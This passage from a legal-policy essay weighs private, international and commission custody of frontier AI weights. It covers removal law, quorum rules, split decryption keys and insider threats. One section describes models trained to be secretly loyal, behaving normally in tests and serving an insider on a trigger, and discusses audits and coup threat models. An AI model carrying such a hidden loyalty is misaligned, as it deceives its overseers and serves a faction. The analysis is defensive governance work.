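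If the government chose most of a custody corporation's directors, it could not call the corporation private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railroad, for refusing to display a political billboard. Amtrak's statute said it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court ruled that it had to respect the First Amendment. The Court reasoned that Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue government goals, and that the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. In 2015 the Court also treated Amtrak as part of the government in a dispute over its role in setting railroad standards.

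*Lebron* did not concern removal, so applying it to removal protections is an inference. If the government appointed most of a custody corporation's directors, a court would probably treat the corporation as a federal body and ask whether it used executive power. The same problem could arise under the Sanders ownership bill if the government's half share let it choose most of a company's board.

A truly private corporation would have very little power over anyone else. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Private organizations may help an agency if the agency makes the final decisions. The Court relied on that principle in 2025, when it upheld the role of a private company that helps the FCC run a telephone and internet subsidy program. But if the Commerce Department made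 the final decision on releasing a model, the president could direct the commerce secretary, and the private board would no longer be an independent check.

A corporation or trust would have only the powers that developers gave it by contract. It could store the weights, require several trustees to approve each copy, and sue a developer that broke the agreement, but it could not search for hidden copies or compel a company that never signed. Within those limits, it is probably the only purely American form in which people who actually control a model could refuse a president and keep their jobs.

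A president who could not remove a custody body's members could still press them in other ways. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted access to two models without replacing anyone at the company. To seize a model's weights, a president would need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without it. The president might claim that authority under laws on emergencies or defense production, but how far those laws reach is unsettled.

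Private control also would not remove the danger from insiders, and the trustees and engineers would not have to answer to Congress as a federal agency does. The arrangement would improve on developer custody only if the trustees were independent of the developer and could check what its engineers did.

### An international consortium

The researchers William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of countries that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that it is a useful alternative to the more familiar examples of the Manhattan Project and CERN (the European physics laboratory), because people will probably use such AI mainly for commercial purposes. Their proposal covers how the AI would be built and owned,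 and custody would follow from those arrangements.

The United States took part in Intelsat through Comsat, a private corporation that Congress chartered in 1962. The president appointed only three of Comsat's fifteen directors, and shareholders elected the rest, but the 1962 law required the president to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments. Comsat started with about 61 percent of Intelsat, so the other members together could not outvote it.

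If a consortium had custody of AI, the president could still direct the use of the model through an American representative who held most of the votes and took instructions from the White House. He could not do so alone if other governments held enough votes to block him, or if they held part of the decryption key. He could not use *Slaughter* to dismiss the foreign representatives, because they would not be American officers.

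An international consortium that only held model weights under an agreement between governments should not count as exercising American executive power, though no court has considered the question. Legal problems would arise if the consortium could give orders to companies in the United States. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat later decisions by the members of an ozone treaty as binding American law, and warned that giving an international body such power would raise serious constitutional questions. An American agency would therefore have to enforce any duty to deposit models, and the president could dismiss its leaders.

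The president could probably also withdraw from the consortium. President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge without deciding whether he had needed Congress's consent. If the only computers holding the model were in the United States, a president who withdrew might also be able to take control of them. Keeping part of the key abroad would make this harder, but a foreign government could then prevent the United States from using a model that the United States had helped pay for. A satellite is also much easier to share than a model, because a member cannot leave with a copy of it.

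Export controls are a more immediate problem. Unless Congress exempted the consortium, the Commerce Department might be able to shut foreign members out of a jointly owned model with an order like the one it sent Anthropic.

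## Whether a commission would hold under pressure

Suppose Congress sets up a five-member commission to hold the weights of one frontier model and requires four votes for each new use. Three members belong to the president's party and two to the other. The president wants the commission to run the model on his political opponents' private messages. The two opposition members refuse, so he fires them, as he probably can since *Slaughter*.

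If the president dismisses two of the five commissioners, the effect depends on how the statute counts votes. If it requires four votes out of five seats, including vacant ones, the remaining three members cannot unlock the weights even when they all agree. If it requires four-fifths of the members in office, three votes are enough, and the dismissals let the president get the weights unlocked.

### How the statute counts votes

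Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, compared the rules of 76 federal commissions. Congress wrote a quorum rule into the statutes of 41. The number is fixed in 28 of those and falls as members leave in only four. The other 35 statutes contain no quorum rule. Commissions that write their own tend to prefer a rule that lets them keep working, and nine of the 35 count only members in office when calculating a quorum.

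The table applies several rules to the example. The last is a clause that Bednar and Phillips drafted for commissions with party limits.

| Rule | Votes needed after the firings | Can the remaining three approve the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five statutory seats | 4 | No |
| Four-fifths of the members in office | 3 | Yes, if all agree |
| Four votes, or everyone in office if fewer than four remain (adapted from the Federal Reserve) | 3 | Yes, if all agree |
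| Majority of those present, with a quorum of three (the NRC) | 2 | Yes |
| No quorum unless members of two parties are in office (Bednar and Phillips) | None would count | No, because all three share a party |

The Federal Reserve Board needs five of seven votes for certain actions. When fewer than five governors are in office, a unanimous vote of those who remain is enough. That exception is fairly safe while presidents cannot easily dismiss governors. At a commission whose members serve at will, the same exception would let the president lower the threshold by dismissing members, in principle to a single vote.

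A grace period for a lost quorum has a similar weakness. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three members to act, but when vacancies leave only two, those two can act for six months. Congress presumably meant to cover the wait for a new appointee. On a commission with custody of frontier AI, if the two remaining members were allies of the president, six months would give them ample time to copy the weights.

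The quorum rule also needs to be in the statute, not just in the commission's regulations. In February 2026 the National Credit Union Administration was still acting with only one of its three seats filled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies* (2026). Its regulations required at least two members to agree, but supporters argued that one could act alone because the statute set no quorum.

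Courts are unlikely to supply a stricter voting rule. In *FTC v. Flotill Products, Inc.* (1967), three FTC commissioners took part in a decision, and only two of them found one of the alleged violations. An appeals court refused to enforce the part of the FTC's order based on that violation because it thought a five-member commission needed three votes, but the Supreme Court reversed.

A commission that expects firings might delegate its powers in advance, as the labor board did before the ruling in *New Process Steel*. Public Knowledge's *Is the Federal Communications Commission Out of Commission?* points out that the ruling relied on a statute requiring three members "at all times", words that the FCC's statute lacks. A custody law should include those words and forbid the commission from delegating any decision to run, copy or release the weights.

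The president could also avoid a vote by describing the new use as part of one the commission had already approved. If it had approved the model for searching intelligence files, a friendly chair might decide that searching opponents' messages was the same task with different data. This would be harder if each permission named the task, the user and the data, and expired after a few weeks.

### Voting rules as a substitute for tenure

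The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the ways Congress could limit presidential influence after *Slaughter*. A supermajority rule would give members from outside the president's party a veto. A quorum rule would give the Senate some control, because the Senate could keep an agency from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. The Service adds that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general rules about how agencies carry out their work.

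Without removal protection, the president can fire a commissioner who would otherwise keep voting no. But if approval always takes four yes votes, however many seats are filled, firing her does not give him another yes vote. He therefore has less reason to fire her, and she has less reason to give in. If he fires her anyway, he needs the Senate to confirm a replacement who will vote his way, so the four-vote rule moves the veto from the two dissenting commissioners to the Senate.

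In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips argues that Congress should require both Democrats and Republicans to be in office before certain commissions can act. He suggests adding the rule to a 2026 bill on cryptocurrency markets. He calls it a "speed-bump" and thinks it would survive *Slaughter* because it wouldn't protect anyone from being fired.

A court would probably treat a voting rule more leniently than a removal rule, but no court has tested a voting rule written to replace protection from removal. The government could argue that executive power must answer to the president, and that Congress has made the use of that power depend on members of a rival party. A plain four-vote rule is less open to that argument because it does not mention parties.

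A reader of Phillips's article commented that President Trump may want a commission that cannot act, and cited the Federal Election Commission. This is a good objection for a regulator, which cannot enforce the law without a quorum, but a weaker one for a custody body, which would keep the model locked. Still, a president who wanted to stop others from using the model, for example to investigate his administration, could do so by firing two members and nominating nobody.

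Bednar and Phillips propose a stronger protection in *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal*. They argue that the removal power comes partly from the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out, so he should not be able to use it to prevent that. He could dismiss a member whose absence would break the quorum only after the Senate had confirmed a replacement. This would help the two dissenters a great deal, but the Supreme Court seems unlikely to accept it. In 2025 the Court kept Wilcox and Harris out of office even though their boards could not act without them.

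The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that these rules can make a commission slow. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees from two presidents. A frontier model that stayed locked for five years would be obsolete by the time the commission could vote on it.

Congress could reduce this drawback by having the full commission approve some emergency uses in advance, such as finding flaws in software that hospitals depend on, but it would have to resist adding a general exception for emergencies. The Atomic Energy Commission's custodians worked under such an exception from 1956, which let military commanders trigger the release of the nuclear weapons they held.

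### The president's next moves

The four-vote rule protects least when one party holds both the presidency and the Senate. A president with three allies left on the commission needs only one more vote, and the party limit lets him nominate an independent or a sympathetic member of the other party. If his party controls the Senate, a simple majority can confirm that nominee within weeks or months. If the opposition controls it, the weights could stay locked until the next election.

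A president might also get around the Senate by filling vacancies while it is in recess. The Constitution allows this, and the appointee can serve until the end of the Senate's next session. Bednar and Phillips note that the Senate can prevent such appointments by never adjourning for ten days or more. But a majority friendly to the president could adjourn to allow one, which would spare its members a vote on an embarrassing nominee. Congress could require that only confirmed members count toward the four votes, though a court might find that this interferes with the recess power.

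The president could name an acting member, even though the law on acting officials does not cover commissions. In early 2025 the administration emptied the board of the Inter-American Foundation, a small development agency, and put an official named Pete Marocco in charge as an acting board member. A federal judge ruled in April that his appointment was unlawful. By then Marocco had canceled most of the foundation's grants, and a ruling against an acting member of an AI custody commission could likewise come too late.

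If appointments take too long, the president might invoke emergency or military powers to order the commission's staff to run the model. Justice Robert Jackson, concurring in the 1952 steel seizure case, wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who defied a clear four-vote requirement would be in that position, unless a court decided that the Constitution gave him sole authority over that use of the model.

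A president who is likely to lose in court can still gain from the delay. Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, on 2 June. That is fast for a constitutional case, but in the same time a president who controlled a frontier model could run it on a great many private messages.

Finally, a president could take over the commission's building. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed most of the board of the U.S. Institute of Peace, which Congress had created to help prevent wars. The three remaining members, who sat on the board because of their government posts, replaced the institute's president. Staff tried to keep the new management out, but officials got into the headquarters on 17 March with the help of the Washington police. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful two months later, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in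 June.

The officials got into the institute even though its staff had locked the door and had a plausible legal case. Federal guards at a custody body would face the same choice as the police did, probably with a presidential order to consider. A voting rule would not physically stop anyone from starting the computers, so the commission would also need a technical lock.

### What shared keys add

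A commission can encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among its members. *TeeDAO* (2026), which presents a design for spreading trust across several secure computers, describes Adi Shamir's cryptographic method for splitting a secret into shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing.

The method works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and four determine a cubic curve. To require four shares out of five, a computer picks random numbers a, b and c and forms the curve f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³, where s is the key. Each member receives one point, such as f(1) or f(2). Any four points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the key. If the computer does the arithmetic in a suitable finite number system, three points fit every possible key equally well, so three members together can learn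 nothing about the key from their shares.

In the example, the three remaining members would have three shares. They could not unlock the weights even if a court misread the statute or they passed a resolution lowering the threshold to three, because the mathematical threshold would in effect still be based on the original number of seats.

Related methods can tie an approval to a particular use. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a system in which custodians jointly approve one operation at a time. A valid approval needs a required number of custodians, and nobody can reuse it or redirect it to another operation. The system also records which custodians contributed, without letting anyone frame an honest one. For a model, this could stop a chair from using an old permission for a new task, provided the machines running the model checked each request against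 the approval.

Replacing members is harder because the three who remain cannot make new shares for the people the Senate confirms. Three shares contain no information about the key, so the remaining members need at least one dismissed member to cooperate. That would give people the president had lawfully fired a veto over a federal agency. Congress would probably require members to hand in their shares when they leave, and a president could demand the shares as government property.

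The members also have to refresh their shares from time to time. In the basic scheme a stolen share stays valid indefinitely, so a thief could steal one a year until he had four. *TeeDAO* describes newer schemes that periodically replace the shares and admit new custodians without changing the key.

Losing shares is also a danger. If four of five shares were required, two deaths or two destroyed devices would make the weights permanently unreadable. The commission would want a backup, but whoever controlled it could bypass the members, so keeping it in a vault under the chair's authority would defeat the purpose of dividing the key. Dividing the key among more people, for example by requiring eight of twelve shares, would make accidents less serious but give a president or a spy more people to approach.

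A shared key works the same way whether its custodians approve willingly or out of fear. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* treats any group that reaches the required number as entitled to approve, even if an attacker controls every member. A president who persuades, threatens or replaces enough share-holders therefore gets a valid key.

The lock also gives little protection once the model is running. The computers have to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls those computers might copy the weights from memory. Cryptographic methods let several computers work on divided data without any of them holding all of it. But *TeeDAO* notes that each multiplication then takes several rounds of messages between the computers. A large model performs an enormous number of multiplications for every word it produces, so this would probably be far too slow.

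### When the threat comes from insiders

Even if the president behaves properly, a few people inside the commission might want the model for themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how such people might use AI to seize a state. They worry that AI would make human conspirators unnecessary, that a few people could get sole access to abilities nobody else can match, and that they could train a model to be secretly loyal to them.

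The four-vote rule is fairly good protection against corrupt commissioners. Suppose each of the five has a one-in-ten chance of secretly working for the developer, independently of the others. The chance that at least four do is about 1 in 2,200, compared with about 1 in 117 for the three needed under majority rule. But if the commission also needs four votes to withdraw a permission, two corrupt members could block the withdrawal, and the chance of having at least two is about 8 percent. Permissions that expire automatically would solve much of that problem.

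Assuming that commissioners would act independently of one another is optimistic, because one president would choose all the first members and one developer might court them all. The technical staff are a bigger worry. If ten engineers could each copy the weights alone, without any commissioner's vote, and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them would is almost 10 percent. Requiring two people at every session, and sending a log to investigators outside the agency, would reduce this risk more than another safeguard for commissioners would.

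Secret loyalty is harder to guard against because it can be built in before the commission receives the model. An insider at the developer might train the model to behave normally in tests but favor him when it recognizes a certain situation. All five commissioners could then follow every rule, approve a harmless use and still run a model that secretly serves him, because neither the voting rule nor the divided key would expose the loyalty.

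Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outside groups audit models for hidden loyalties, examining the training data and code as well as the finished model. A custody law could make this audit a condition of accepting the weights. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to build security that even senior executives cannot get around. At a custody body, that security would have to apply to the chair. No audit can yet guarantee that a model has no hidden loyalty, so the commission would still be taking some risk.

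Two of their other recommendations count against a single custodian. They want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group is far ahead of everyone who might oppose it. They also advise governments not to centralize AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. A commission that gathered the best models in one place would give whoever captured it the kind of advantage they warn about.

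A custody body could meet this concern partly by giving outside evaluators and the opposition members' own staff enough access to understand what the model can do. They could use the model through a monitored connection without holding the weights. The commission's insiders would then find it harder to conceal a new capability, though the evaluators and staff would still have less power than someone who controlled the machines. Giving more people access would also increase the risk of misuse.

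### Objections to commissions as custodians

The most familiar objection is that a commission would be too slow. A developer's chief executive can approve an urgent use in minutes, while five commissioners need papers, advice and a meeting. The commission can approve uses in advance for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. In other emergencies, it will sometimes refuse or delay a use that would have done good. Supporters have to argue that the safeguard is worth this loss, which is easier to argue for a few models with dangerous abilities than for the models that ordinary businesses use every day.

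Critics also expect leaks. A bipartisan commission brings together political rivals, each with a motive to tell reporters what the other side is doing. Such leaks may be useful, since they could expose a president's improper request. Theft of the weights is a separate risk, and commissioners who hold only shares of a key never need to handle the weights. The harder problem is whether a government agency can protect a system that foreign intelligence services want to break into. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A custody body would need much better security, and the developers have not proved that they can provide it either.

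The industry might capture the commission. The commission's engineers would probably come from the companies whose models it held, and might hope to return to them. Party limits would not prevent this, because Democrats and Republicans can both be friendly to the same company. The industry could also spend money to influence Congress, which would write the commission's rules and confirm its members. Phillips reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent some $170 million on politics in the 2024 election cycle and had already spent $189 million in the 2026 cycle when he wrote. Long bans on working for developers after leaving the commission would help, if the commission paid enough that good engineers would still take the job.

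The accountability objection is that nobody elected the two members who can stop the president. Roberts made a similar argument about independent agencies in general. A partial answer is that the dissenters can withhold the model but not use it, so they have much less power than a regulator that writes rules and imposes fines. Since *Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss them and defend his choice of replacements before the Senate. But withholding a model can lead to deaths, for instance if it could have stopped an attack on a power grid. The commission should therefore have to publish its votes and reasons, after a delay where secrecy requires one.

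The objection with the weakest reply is that other copies of the model may exist. The developer may keep a backup, and a cloud company or an allied government may have a copy. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is blank but cannot prove that no other copy exists. If the developer still has the model, a president whom the commission refuses can pressure the developer instead.

Congress could reduce this risk by requiring model locking (encryption of the weights during training), with the commission holding the key. This is much more intrusive than asking for a deposit after training, and it would not affect models that other companies or countries build. Once a rival releases an equally capable model, the locked copy gives its holder little power that others lack, and the commission would have little reason to keep guarding it.
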